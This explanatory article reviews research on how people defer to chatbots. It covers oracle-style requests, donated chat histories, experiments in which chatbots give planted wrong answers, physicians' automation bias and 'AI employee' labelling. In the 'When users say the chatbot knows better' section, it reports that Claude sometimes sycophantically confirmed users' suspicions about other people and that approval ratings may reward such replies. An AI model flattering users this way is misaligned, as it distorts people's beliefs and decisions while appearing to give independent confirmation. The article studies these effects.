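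A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then sorted prompts into these eight roles or a ninth category for everything else. Its labels matched those of each of two human annotators on just over 70 percent of a test sample, compared with 11 percent for random guessing. The annotators agreed with each other about as often.

The researchers applied this method to about 68,000 public prompts. Most came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and the rest came from ThoughtTrace, a smaller set from 2026. Only 18 percent of the WildChat prompts and 38 percent of the ThoughtTrace prompts fitted any of the eight roles. More than 90 percent of requests were oracle requests when people wanted to understand someone or judge something, compared with about half when they wanted to choose an action or write a message. In ThoughtTrace, men, people aged 34 and under, and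 people who used AI at least weekly made more oracle requests than others.

The 90 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the method classifies how people ask, not whether they treat the answer as a verdict or as one opinion among several. "Why do I keep procrastinating?" counts as an oracle request and "List common reasons for procrastination" doesn't, but hardly anyone would phrase it the second way to a friend. Some people who ask the first question may just be asking for a list of possibilities in the usual way.

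The WildChat record offers little evidence that oracle use was growing in those years. The overall share of oracle requests didn't change significantly. Requests for interpretations and evaluations rose relative to other personal questions, but the increases were barely statistically significant. With several roles tested on 14 months of data, one or two such results could easily occur by chance. The rise in evaluations also weakened when the researchers counted each user equally. There was stronger evidence that requests for strategies declined.

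### Fifty-two people's histories

Researchers can't follow the same person for long in public collections, so Cheng and colleagues asked people to donate their chat histories. They looked for Americans with more than 50 chatbot conversations who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. Of 932 people who began the survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished. Their 140,834 messages run from December 2022 to August 2026.

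Within each person's record, the odds that a personal question was an oracle request rose by a factor of 1.40 a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.20 to 1.63). The odds are the number of oracle requests divided by the number of other personal questions. If someone began with 50 of each, her odds would rise from 1 to 1.4 in a year, and the share of her personal questions that were oracle requests would rise from 50 percent to about 58 percent.

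Yet oracle requests as a share of all messages stayed flat. An invented user shows how both can be true:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Personal questions | 200 | 343 |
| Oracle requests | 100 | 200 |
| Oracle share of personal questions | 50% | 58% |
| Oracle share of all messages | 10% | 10% |

She asks for twice as many verdicts as before, but she uses the chatbot twice as much for everything, and personal questions make up a smaller part of the total. The real donors' messages also roughly doubled each year, and their oracle requests grew by a factor of 2.27. Requests for ghost-writing fell as a share of the total. When the researchers excluded writing, oracle requests did grow as a share of the remaining messages, with the odds rising by a factor of 1.30 a year.

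In their personal questions, the donors therefore asked less often for options and more often for interpretations and decisions. This doesn't show that AI verdicts made up a larger share of their chatbot use, and 52 heavy users who were willing to upload their histories can't be treated as representative of the public. The chatbots also changed a great deal between 2022 and 2026. A person who asks a much better model for a decision may be deferring more because its answers justify more deference.

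### What people think they ask for

Before showing the donors their results, Cheng and colleagues asked them to rank the ways they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. When an oracle role was among a donor's three most frequent uses, the donor had ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 49 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for the alternative roles. As a group, the donors ranked asking for considerations and perspectives second, but in their records it came second to last, and asking for decisions came first.

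Some of the gap may come from donors interpreting the roles differently from how the sorting model applied them. But in written comments, 51 of the 52 donors accepted the analysis as accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. One wrote that they knew they used it a lot, "but not 66% of the time!" Another said they let the AI decide when they were under stress and went back to working things out themselves once life calmed down.

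This is a reason to distrust surveys of how much people rely on AI, including Elon's. People may honestly report that they use a chatbot to think things through, even though they ask it for a conclusion in most of their messages.

The donors had mixed reactions to what they saw. Twenty-five thought they used AI about the right amount, 23 thought they used it more than they would like, and 4 thought they used it less than they would like. Nineteen said they meant to use it less as an oracle, while seven wanted to use AI more. The researchers had described oracle use to them as "Tell me what to think or do" and the alternative as "Help me work it out myself". Few people would be proud of the first, so the wording may have influenced their answers. Nobody checked whether the 19 changed their habits.

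### Why people ask for verdicts

Cheng and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment to test whether people ask an AI for verdicts more readily than they ask a person. Each of 520 participants discussed a work or relationship decision they were unsure about. The researchers told some that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant, but everyone talked to one of three AI models, which posed as a human with the second group.

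People who thought they were talking to an AI made oracle requests in 20.0 percent of their messages, compared with 11.1 percent for the others. But models write differently when playing a human, and their replies could have prompted different questions. The researchers therefore also looked at each person's second message, written after a single reply, and the gap remained, at 16.9 percent versus 7.9 percent. That reply could still have influenced the second message, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of believing one is talking to an AI.

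Participants in the AI group had also offered a metaphor for AI before the conversation, and those with warmer metaphors were more likely to make an oracle request. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people turn to chatbots for verdicts because they see them as both competent and kind. Warmth shouldn't matter much if people consulted chatbots only because they thought them cleverer and more objective than humans.

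The chatbot's manner may also affect how often people make oracle requests. The researchers reanalysed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked regularly to a chatbot that affirmed them, one that challenged them, or a balanced one that did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4 percent of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5 percent to the challenging one and 4.4 percent to the balanced one, so the higher rate wasn't specific to flattery. The gaps didn't widen over the three weeks.

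The chatbot that contradicted users raised oracle requests as much as the one that flattered them, so flattery can't explain the rise. Both chatbots took a side, and when the researchers classified the replies, both gave more verdicts than the balanced chatbot. A user who keeps getting verdicts may learn to ask for them. The effect was small, about one extra oracle request per hundred messages.

### Chatbots that hand the question back

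Cheng and colleagues also tried to make the answers less oracular. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, an oracular answer tells her to do one. A less oracular answer could describe PhD programmes or help her think about what she wants from one.

One method was to add a line to the prompt about the user's goal. Models gave fewer oracular answers when told that the user wanted to work the matter out herself, and more when told that she wanted a fast answer. When the researchers let the models choose the goal, the three large commercial models chose a fast answer as the goal 47 to 58 percent of the time. The other method was to train models further on pairs of replies, with the less oracular reply marked as better. It worked about as well on the four smaller open models they tried.

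Both had drawbacks. The models that gave the fewest verdicts scored lower on an automated measure of quality. In a test with 198 people, participants chose the retrained models' replies over the originals only 46 percent of the time. When asked which reply would help them develop their own interpretation, they chose the retrained models' replies 53 percent of the time, which is too close to half to distinguish from chance. The donors had seemed keener on getting help to think for themselves. When asked how a chatbot should handle personal questions, 22 of the 52 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusions, 24 wanted an equal balance, and only 6 leaned towards being told what to do.

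### When users say the chatbot knows better

Oracle requests are ordinary, and most are probably harmless. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for the more worrying cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, use the term "disempowerment potential" for a conversation's potential to leave someone with false beliefs, replace their own moral judgements, or lead to actions that don't fit their values. One Claude model screened the conversations, and another rated this potential in the remaining ones from none to severe.

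They also rated "authority projection", the closest thing in these records to treating a chatbot as a superintelligence. In a mild case, the user says something like "you're the expert on this". In a moderate case, the user regularly puts the AI's judgement above their own, with phrases such as "you know better than me". In a severe case, the user submits to the AI completely. Some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, though the most common pattern was to treat it as an expert or mentor. The engineer's remark about fuels would count as mild at most.

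Severe disempowerment potential was rare. Its most common form, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

Disempowerment potential was generally higher when users projected more authority onto Claude, and there were more signs that disempowerment had occurred. This is the most direct evidence in the chat records that believing in the chatbot's superiority is associated with worse outcomes, but it is only a correlation. People in a crisis may be more likely both to submit to a chatbot and to make choices they regret. The same model rated both the user's submission and the disempowerment from the same transcript, so one rating could have influenced the other. Sharma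 and colleagues report that over 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

The conversations often concerned things Claude was badly placed to know. Where there was a risk of distorted beliefs, the most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. A user who asks whether her partner is manipulating her has years of evidence about him, while the chatbot has only her account of a quarrel. Lange advises people not to defer in situations like this, however good the system is in general. The risk usually came from Claude sycophantically agreeing with what the user already suspected, and rarely from outright invention. Such a user may mistake this agreement for independent confirmation by a superior mind.

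Transcripts seldom show what users did after the conversation. In the engineer's case, the log would contain her question about coke and the answer 28.0, but not the budget. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018 percent of conversations that the user had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then returned to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. The count includes only users who reported this in the same conversation, so the true figure is probably higher.

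Claude's users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a separate set of rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-ups at a higher rate than average. Such conversations also became more common over the year, although the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings could reflect a real desire to defer. They also warn that developers who train models on users' immediate approval may fail to discourage these replies, or even reward them. People usually rate a reply before they find out how the advice turned out, so the engineer, who had her figure in exactly the format she wanted, would have had no reason to withhold a thumbs-up.

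## Experiments in which the chatbot gives wrong answers

Experimenters set questions with known answers, give a chatbot to some people and not to others, and decide in advance when it will be wrong. This lets them find out what users would have answered alone, which a chat log doesn't show, and whether the chatbot was right, which a log seldom shows.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which introduced the term "cognitive surrender", reports three such experiments with 1,372 people. Participants tried seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think of ten, which would make the bat alone cost $1.10.

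In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory. 121 worked alone, and 238 had a chatbot, GPT-4o, beside each puzzle, which they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong answer to each puzzle, with a short explanation. Participants learned about this only afterwards.

People without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. Access also raised people's average confidence to 77.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, 11.7 points higher than for people working alone, and their confidence didn't fall reliably as the number of wrong answers went up.

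### How many people surrendered

The 79.8 percent figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach without help. Shaw and Nave didn't ask participants for an answer before the advice, so someone who had already thought "ten cents" and then got the same answer from the chatbot counts as having followed it.

The group averages give a rough estimate of the harm from wrong answers. On puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, access lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, and people consulted it on 52.8 percent of those puzzles. If access had no effect on people who didn't consult the chatbot, every hundred consultations led to about 27 fewer right answers. By the same reasoning, when the chatbot was right, every hundred consultations led to about 46 more. A loss of 27 in a hundred is serious, but much less than 80.

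Shaw and Nave also pooled all three experiments and classified every consultation in which the chatbot was wrong. In 73.2 percent, the person gave the chatbot's answer, which the researchers counted as surrender. In 19.7 percent, the person rejected it and solved the puzzle, which the researchers counted as cognitive offloading. In the other 7.1 percent, the person rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

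This classification infers how people thought from what they answered. Someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation line by line and found it convincing counts as surrendering, just like someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation. Someone who copied a right answer without checking it isn't counted, even though surrender is defined as a lack of scrutiny.

### When the chatbot is worth having

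The formula for team accuracy shows whether these habits helped or hurt. In the first experiment, people with access gave the right answer 71.0 percent of the time when the chatbot was right (a) and 31.5 percent of the time when it was wrong (r). Both rates include the puzzles on which they never consulted it. If q is again the probability that the chatbot is right, then:

team accuracy = 0.710·q + 0.315·(1 − q) = 0.315 + 0.395·q

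People working alone scored 45.8 percent, so access to the chatbot raises scores when 0.315 + 0.395·q is more than 0.458, or when the chatbot is right more than about 36 percent of the time. Someone who accepts every answer scores q. This is higher than the score from the participants' own mix of following, rejecting and ignoring answers when q is more than 0.315 + 0.395·q, or above about 52 percent.

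| Chatbot is right | No chatbot | Participants' own mix | Accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 43% | 30% |
| 36% | 46% | 46% | 36% |
| 50% | 46% | 51% | 50% |
| 52% | 46% | 52% | 52% |
| 70% | 46% | 59% | 70% |
| 90% | 46% | 67% | 90% |
| 99% | 46% | 71% | 99% |

The chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time, so access to it did slightly more good than harm, even though people followed most of the wrong answers they saw. If the chatbot were right 90 percent of the time and people used it the same way, they would leave 33 of every 100 puzzles unsolved. Under-reliance would then be the larger problem, because people would have ignored or rejected a correct answer on 26 of those puzzles, while the chatbot would have been wrong on only 7.

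Much of that under-reliance comes from people who never opened the chat. Those who opened it accepted nearly all the chatbot's right answers and rejected about a fifth of its wrong ones, so they would do better by accepting every answer only if the chatbot were right more than about 73 percent of the time.

When the chatbot was 90 percent accurate, participants would have scored higher by surrendering to it more often. Shaw and Nave make a similar point, writing that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy. But their participants had no way to know whether the chatbot was 50 or 90 percent accurate, and they used it heavily anyway.

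### Would the same people treat a better chatbot the same way?

The table holds a and r fixed as the chatbot improves, but they are unlikely to stay fixed for real users. People would probably consult a better chatbot more often and so use more of its right answers. They might also check its answers less, for the same reasons that they find the hundredth answer easier to skim than the twentieth.

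The kind of mistake would change too. Anyone who spends a minute on the sum can see that the planted answer of "ten cents" is wrong. A chatbot that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis is unlikely to get the price of the ball wrong, and more of its remaining mistakes will be like the engineer's 28.0, which nobody could detect just by thinking about it. Without a table of heating values, her r for that question is close to zero.

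In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly people react to the number of errors they see. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams of boxes joined by arrows. Some people saw it fail once, some three times and some five, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complicated ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents whenever it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and people paid it only if they had bid at least that much, so their best bid was what they thought the chance was worth.

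Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding 90, 70 or 50 percent of the time should have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents, but the average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. People bid less for a worse tool, but the average bid fell by less than a quarter when the failure rate rose from 10 to 50 percent. The bids were low overall, perhaps because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and doubted that they could, or because they disliked gambling.

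If people react as weakly to a chatbot's record, they will be slow to start using one that has become very good and slow to stop using one that has become worse. But Anthis and colleagues' bids measured only willingness to use a tool, not how carefully people would check its output.

The researchers had also expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complicated ones, since a tool that fails at an easy task looks less predictable. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. Only people who rarely read or watched anything about AI seemed to bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones, and the researchers hadn't planned the analysis that showed this. Most participants evidently didn't see failures on easy tasks as a stronger warning than failures on hard ones, perhaps because they had already heard that AI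 fails at unexpected tasks.

### Deadlines, pay and feedback

Real users are often in a hurry. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 485 people had the chatbot on all but one puzzle, and about half of them had a deadline of 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without the chatbot, the deadline cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent.

Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, those with a deadline solved 71.3 percent of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1 percent when it was wrong. Correct help therefore more than made up for the lost time. The deadline had little effect on how often people followed wrong answers (72.3 percent with it, 74.6 percent without), but those who rejected a wrong answer under time pressure usually failed to solve the puzzle anyway.

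The third experiment, with 450 people recruited online, encouraged some of them to be careful by giving them 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and by telling them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They overrode 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent among people without these incentives and feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2 percent compared with 87.6 percent, so they weren't simply more suspicious of everything.

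| | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback helped people just as much when they had no chatbot. Careful people solve more puzzles alone, so a chatbot has to be more accurate to help them. With the rates in the second row, access helps only when the chatbot is right more than about 53 percent of the time, and accepting every answer works best only above about 71 percent. The chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time and gave careful people no advantage. The figures for working alone are less certain than the others because each person contributed only one puzzle to them.

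Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so either could have caused the improvement. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested feedback separately in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Their participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation measured how much it still influenced them.

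When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, people couldn't work out which kind they were talking to from five minutes of conversation on each question. The chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and the one that had always been right did no better, at 38 percent.

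Feedback worked mainly by reducing trust. People relied heavily on the chatbot from the start, and relied on it less only after they saw evidence of mistakes. They were also more willing to follow a chatbot than a human adviser. In the fourth experiment, which included feedback, chatbots persuaded participants 83 percent of the time, while other participants persuaded them 65 percent of the time. The engineer is similarly inclined to trust the chatbot from the start, and nothing will correct that unless somebody checks her budget.

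### Losing the option of "I don't know"

Most experiments on reliance count only right and wrong answers, but someone who lacks a fact can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this option in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong.

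In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 percent. The live model had failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the next experiment, Study 1b, used answers saved from the first. In Study 1b, the share of questions declined was 44 percent without AI and 3 percent with it.

The second study also measured people's confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. With nothing at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, while the share of right answers dropped from 28 to 10 percent.

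Other participants in that study earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. People with AI still declined only 2 percent of the questions and got 17 percent right, while people without it declined 21 percent and got 33 percent right. At those rates, a person with AI would lose about 38 cents over six questions, and a person without it would lose about 8 cents.

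Under that payment rule, answering makes sense for anyone who is more than 50 percent sure. People with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, so they were right to answer given what they believed, but they were wrong to believe the chatbot. People without AI reported an average confidence of 37.7, so they should have declined far more than the fifth of questions that they did.

In two more studies, people saw a reminder of the payment rule at every question. In the last one, the AI's answer also appeared automatically, like the summary a search engine shows above its results.

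| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% |

Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered a prediction that stakes would make people decline more often but that AI would weaken this effect. The data didn't support this prediction in any of the three studies. In Study 3, for example, stakes added 9 points without AI and 6 points with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Proportionally, stakes had a larger effect on people with AI, who declined about four times as often as without stakes. They also asked for the AI's advice less often and got more answers right. Even ten cents made some people reconsider, but those with AI still declined much less often than those without it.

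The researchers argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was almost always wrong. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what a person has reason to expect, and nobody had told participants that these were trick questions or shown them how they were doing. People who could consult a film critic would also say "I don't know" less often, and that would be reasonable.

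The lower scores of people with AI are better evidence of over-reliance. When nothing was at stake, people without AI got 27.5 percent of the questions right across the studies, and people with AI got 9.2 percent right. Some people with AI must have given a detail the model had made up instead of one they remembered or could have guessed.

The experiment doesn't measure how often users today would meet questions that a chatbot gets wrong. In July 2026 Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were often right on all but the hardest, about what the heroine of an Italian comedy drives. The correct answer is a blue Toyota Aygo, but one model said a scooter, another said she had no car of her own and the third named a different Toyota. Anyone who asked two of them would have had a reason to say "I don't know".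 The researchers haven't tested whether people are as quick to stop saying "I don't know" when the AI is usually right, though doing so would then be less harmful.

### Overrating the result

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) studied confidence without planting errors in the chatbot's answers. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, they gave 246 Americans 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and an ordinary version of ChatGPT to use. Participants had to type at least one prompt per question, and at the end they estimated how many questions they had got right. *Computers in Human Behavior* published the study in October 2025.

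| Average score out of 20 | Actual | Participants' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Person with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| ChatGPT alone | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Person without AI | 9.5 | 11.6 |

The actual score without AI comes from an earlier study of 3,543 people who answered the same questions. The ChatGPT users scored about three and a half points higher than those people, and overestimated their own scores by about the same amount.

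Participants overestimated ChatGPT's score by even more, about four points. They correctly ranked themselves slightly below it, so they may have misjudged their own scores largely because they misjudged ChatGPT's. Someone who believes the chatbot gets nearly 18 out of 20, and mostly copies it, could reasonably guess 16.5 for themselves. The four-point overestimate is also the closest measure in these experiments of how inflated people's opinion of a chatbot can be, and it concerns a 2024 model on a task where its real score was mediocre.

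Participants also could not tell very well which answers to doubt. Their average confidence was 82 out of 100 on questions they got right and 77 on those they got wrong. According to HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from a Finnish research institute, most people rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, and many pasted the question in and accepted the reply. This gave them few chances to notice a problem. Fernandes and colleagues found similar results in a second experiment with 452 people, in which they offered money for accurate self-assessment and recruited their own comparison group without AI.

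Low pay can't fully explain why participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers. Most of them came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for small payments. Those in the film studies earned a basic 30 pence, which gave them little reason to think hard about questions such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. But participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment worked in private cubicles in a laboratory, and they followed wrong answers about as often as the online participants did.

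### Trust, training and experience

Some people resisted wrong answers much better than others. Shaw and Nave gave their participants a short questionnaire about trust in AI and a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation above average on trust (higher than about five people in six) had 3.5 times the average person's odds of following a wrong answer. People equally far above average on fluid intelligence had about a quarter of the average person's odds. People who enjoy hard thinking also did better when the chatbot was wrong, and Jones and colleagues found that such people were the hardest to persuade.

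The result for trust is consistent with belief in the chatbot causing over-reliance, but does not prove it. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so those who had relied on the chatbot and thought this had gone well may have reported more trust as a result. The questions were also about trust in general, not about whether the chatbot was cleverer than the user.

In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more than others did. The correlation was 0.21, so self-rated understanding accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in how much people overestimated.

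*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had the most relevant training of any participants in these experiments. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult ChatGPT's recommendations and their usual references. Half of them saw unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

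Physicians given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores are averages over six cases, and only three of them had errors in the recommendations. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the flawed ones by an average of about 28 points. Only about 70 percent of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

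The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so these physicians might have done as badly or worse without AI. The cases were fictitious, whereas a doctor with a real patient would have more to lose from a wrong diagnosis and could order another test.

Long experience seems to help. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the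 figures were 82 and 46 percent.

The product was fake and was not a chatbot, and a clinic would probably soon stop using a system that was wrong on 12 of 40 cases. But these radiologists could look at the image, a source of evidence that the engineer lacked, and even the most experienced got more than half of those 12 cases wrong.

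## Experiments that change what people believe about the AI

People who trust AI more also follow more of its wrong answers, but that correlation doesn't show which came first. To test whether a belief causes over-reliance, experimenters have to show everyone the same answers or documents and tell each group something different about the source. If one group then checks less carefully, the description must be the reason. The oracle study's comparison of supposed AI and human partners doesn't meet this standard because the models also wrote differently in the two groups.

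### An employee called ALEX-3

Some companies give their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. According to The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), Emma Wiles of Boston University came across the practice at a conference, where two human resources executives recommended it for raising productivity. She and three researchers from Boston Consulting Group then tested how it affects managers' checking of the AI's work.

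*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Those who returned about a week later had 20 minutes to find the errors in five job descriptions or budgets. State of Brand's *New Data Proves Your 'AI Employee' Is Destroying Trust* (2026) describes two of the planted errors. One budget claimed a contract would reduce costs, but the attached spreadsheet showed them going up, and one entry-level job required more than ten years of experience. A careful reader could spot either error without looking anything up, which isn't true of the engineer's heating value.

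Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts. Others read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee on their team, and the rest that it was Alex, a human employee on their team. The researchers scored each review with a measure called F1. It combines recall, the share of the planted errors that the manager flagged, with precision, the share of the manager's flags that were real errors:

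F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On average, calling the AI an employee rather than a tool had no significant effect on F1 or on any other main outcome. Managers with the tool label scored 48 out of 100. Those with the AI-employee label scored less than half a point lower, with a margin of error of about four points either way. This result is consistent with a small loss of care among managers in general, but not with a large one. The scores cover 713 of the 1,261 managers, because many never took part in the experiment, failed an attention check or submitted no review.

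### Where the AI is already on the chart

The label did matter for the 23 percent of surveyed managers who said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation chart or workflow chart. The table shows the effect of the AI-employee label compared with the tool label, in points, using figures from the March 2026 draft of the paper.

| Outcome | All managers | No AI agents on the chart | AI agents on the chart |
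|---|---|---|---|
| Review score (F1) | −0.4 | +1.5 | −6.9 |
| Asked for a second reviewer when this could cost them | +2.6 | −3.1 | +22.1 |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | −1.7 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | +3.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |

Managers in the last column had an average F1 of 44 with the tool label, so the 6.9-point drop is about 16 percent. The human label caused no such drop, so general carelessness in supervising doesn't explain it.

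Wiles and colleagues think the phrase "AI employee" changes behaviour only where the organisation has made it credible. A manager whose company has no AI employees may have assumed ALEX-3 was fictional. But companies that put AI on the organisation chart also tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI, and either difference could be the cause. The researchers repeated the analysis with daily AI use, working in the technology industry and company size in place of the chart, and none produced the same pattern. An unmeasured difference could still explain the result, since managers weren't randomly assigned to companies.

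The subgroup is also small. If its share was the same among the managers who submitted reviews, only about 55 of its members saw each label. A gap in F1 this large between the subgroup and everyone else would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. The evidence is stronger for the extra requests for a second reviewer and weaker for the shift in responsibility. The public part of the study's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* by Bedard et al. (2026), doesn't mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers planned this comparison before they saw the data.

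Managers in these companies were somewhat more likely than others to say they review AI-generated content more thoroughly (66 percent versus 59 percent). With the tool label, they scored 44 and the others scored 49.

### Why press reports say 18 percent

HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which covers the version of the paper published in July 2026, reports the drop as about 16 percent, and only among the 23 percent of managers with AI on the chart. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarizes the BCG researchers' *Harvard Business Review* article, says managers found 18 percent fewer errors.

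The 16 percent and 18 percent figures probably measure different things. The 16 percent refers to F1, which falls both when a manager misses an error and when they flag something that isn't one. The article's 18 percent is probably the drop in recall, the share of errors caught. In the March draft, recall in the subgroup fell by about 7 points from 37 percent, a drop of 19 percent, and the article likely used a slightly different analysis. Out of 100 planted errors, a typical manager in these companies would miss most under either label, catching 37 with the tool label and about 30 with the AI-employee label.

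The more serious problem is that much of the coverage left out the subgroup. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* for *MIT Technology Review*, wrote that people caught 18 percent fewer errors. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* for *Fortune*, likewise wrote that the group with the AI employee found fewer errors. Anyone who read only these articles would think that giving the AI a job title makes managers in general careless, but the experiment found no such effect.

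### Not my job

The managers in the subgroup didn't become more confident about signing off ALEX-3's work, and the share who asked for another reviewer rose from 50 to about 72 percent. If they had taken ALEX-3 for a superior mind, they should have felt more confident and seen less need for a second opinion. Wiles told HCAMag that the managers didn't necessarily think the AI was so good, but felt that checking its work was "already not my job." One manager in the study worked at a company with an AI agent named Kevin. Krass says in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that when something went wrong there, people asked why Kevin had made a mistake.

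Asking for a second reviewer was usually the right choice under the experiment's rules, although Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, described the requests to Rogelberg as "passing the buck". A manager who asked gained three bonus tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Most had caught fewer than half. In the subgroup, managers who saw the AI-employee label did a worse job of checking, but the share who correctly chose whether to ask was about 17 percentage points higher.

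The three descriptions differed in more than the label. In the tool version, the manager had recently started using the tool and had produced the drafts with it, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A manager could reasonably trust a system a little more after six months, and people may also check their own work differently from a subordinate's. Wiles similarly says that people who find a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might eventually blame Steve.

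An employer's approval may have a similar effect. HCAMag reports that managers tend to assume their organisation wouldn't have given them a bad AI employee. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), a study of staff who used a company chatbot for human resources questions, suggests that trust in the employer can replace careful checking when an approved system gives a fluent answer. The engineer might check the chatbot's answers less carefully if her firm had installed it, even if she thought it no cleverer. Neither study isolated the effect of the employer's approval.

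### Machines, tools and companions

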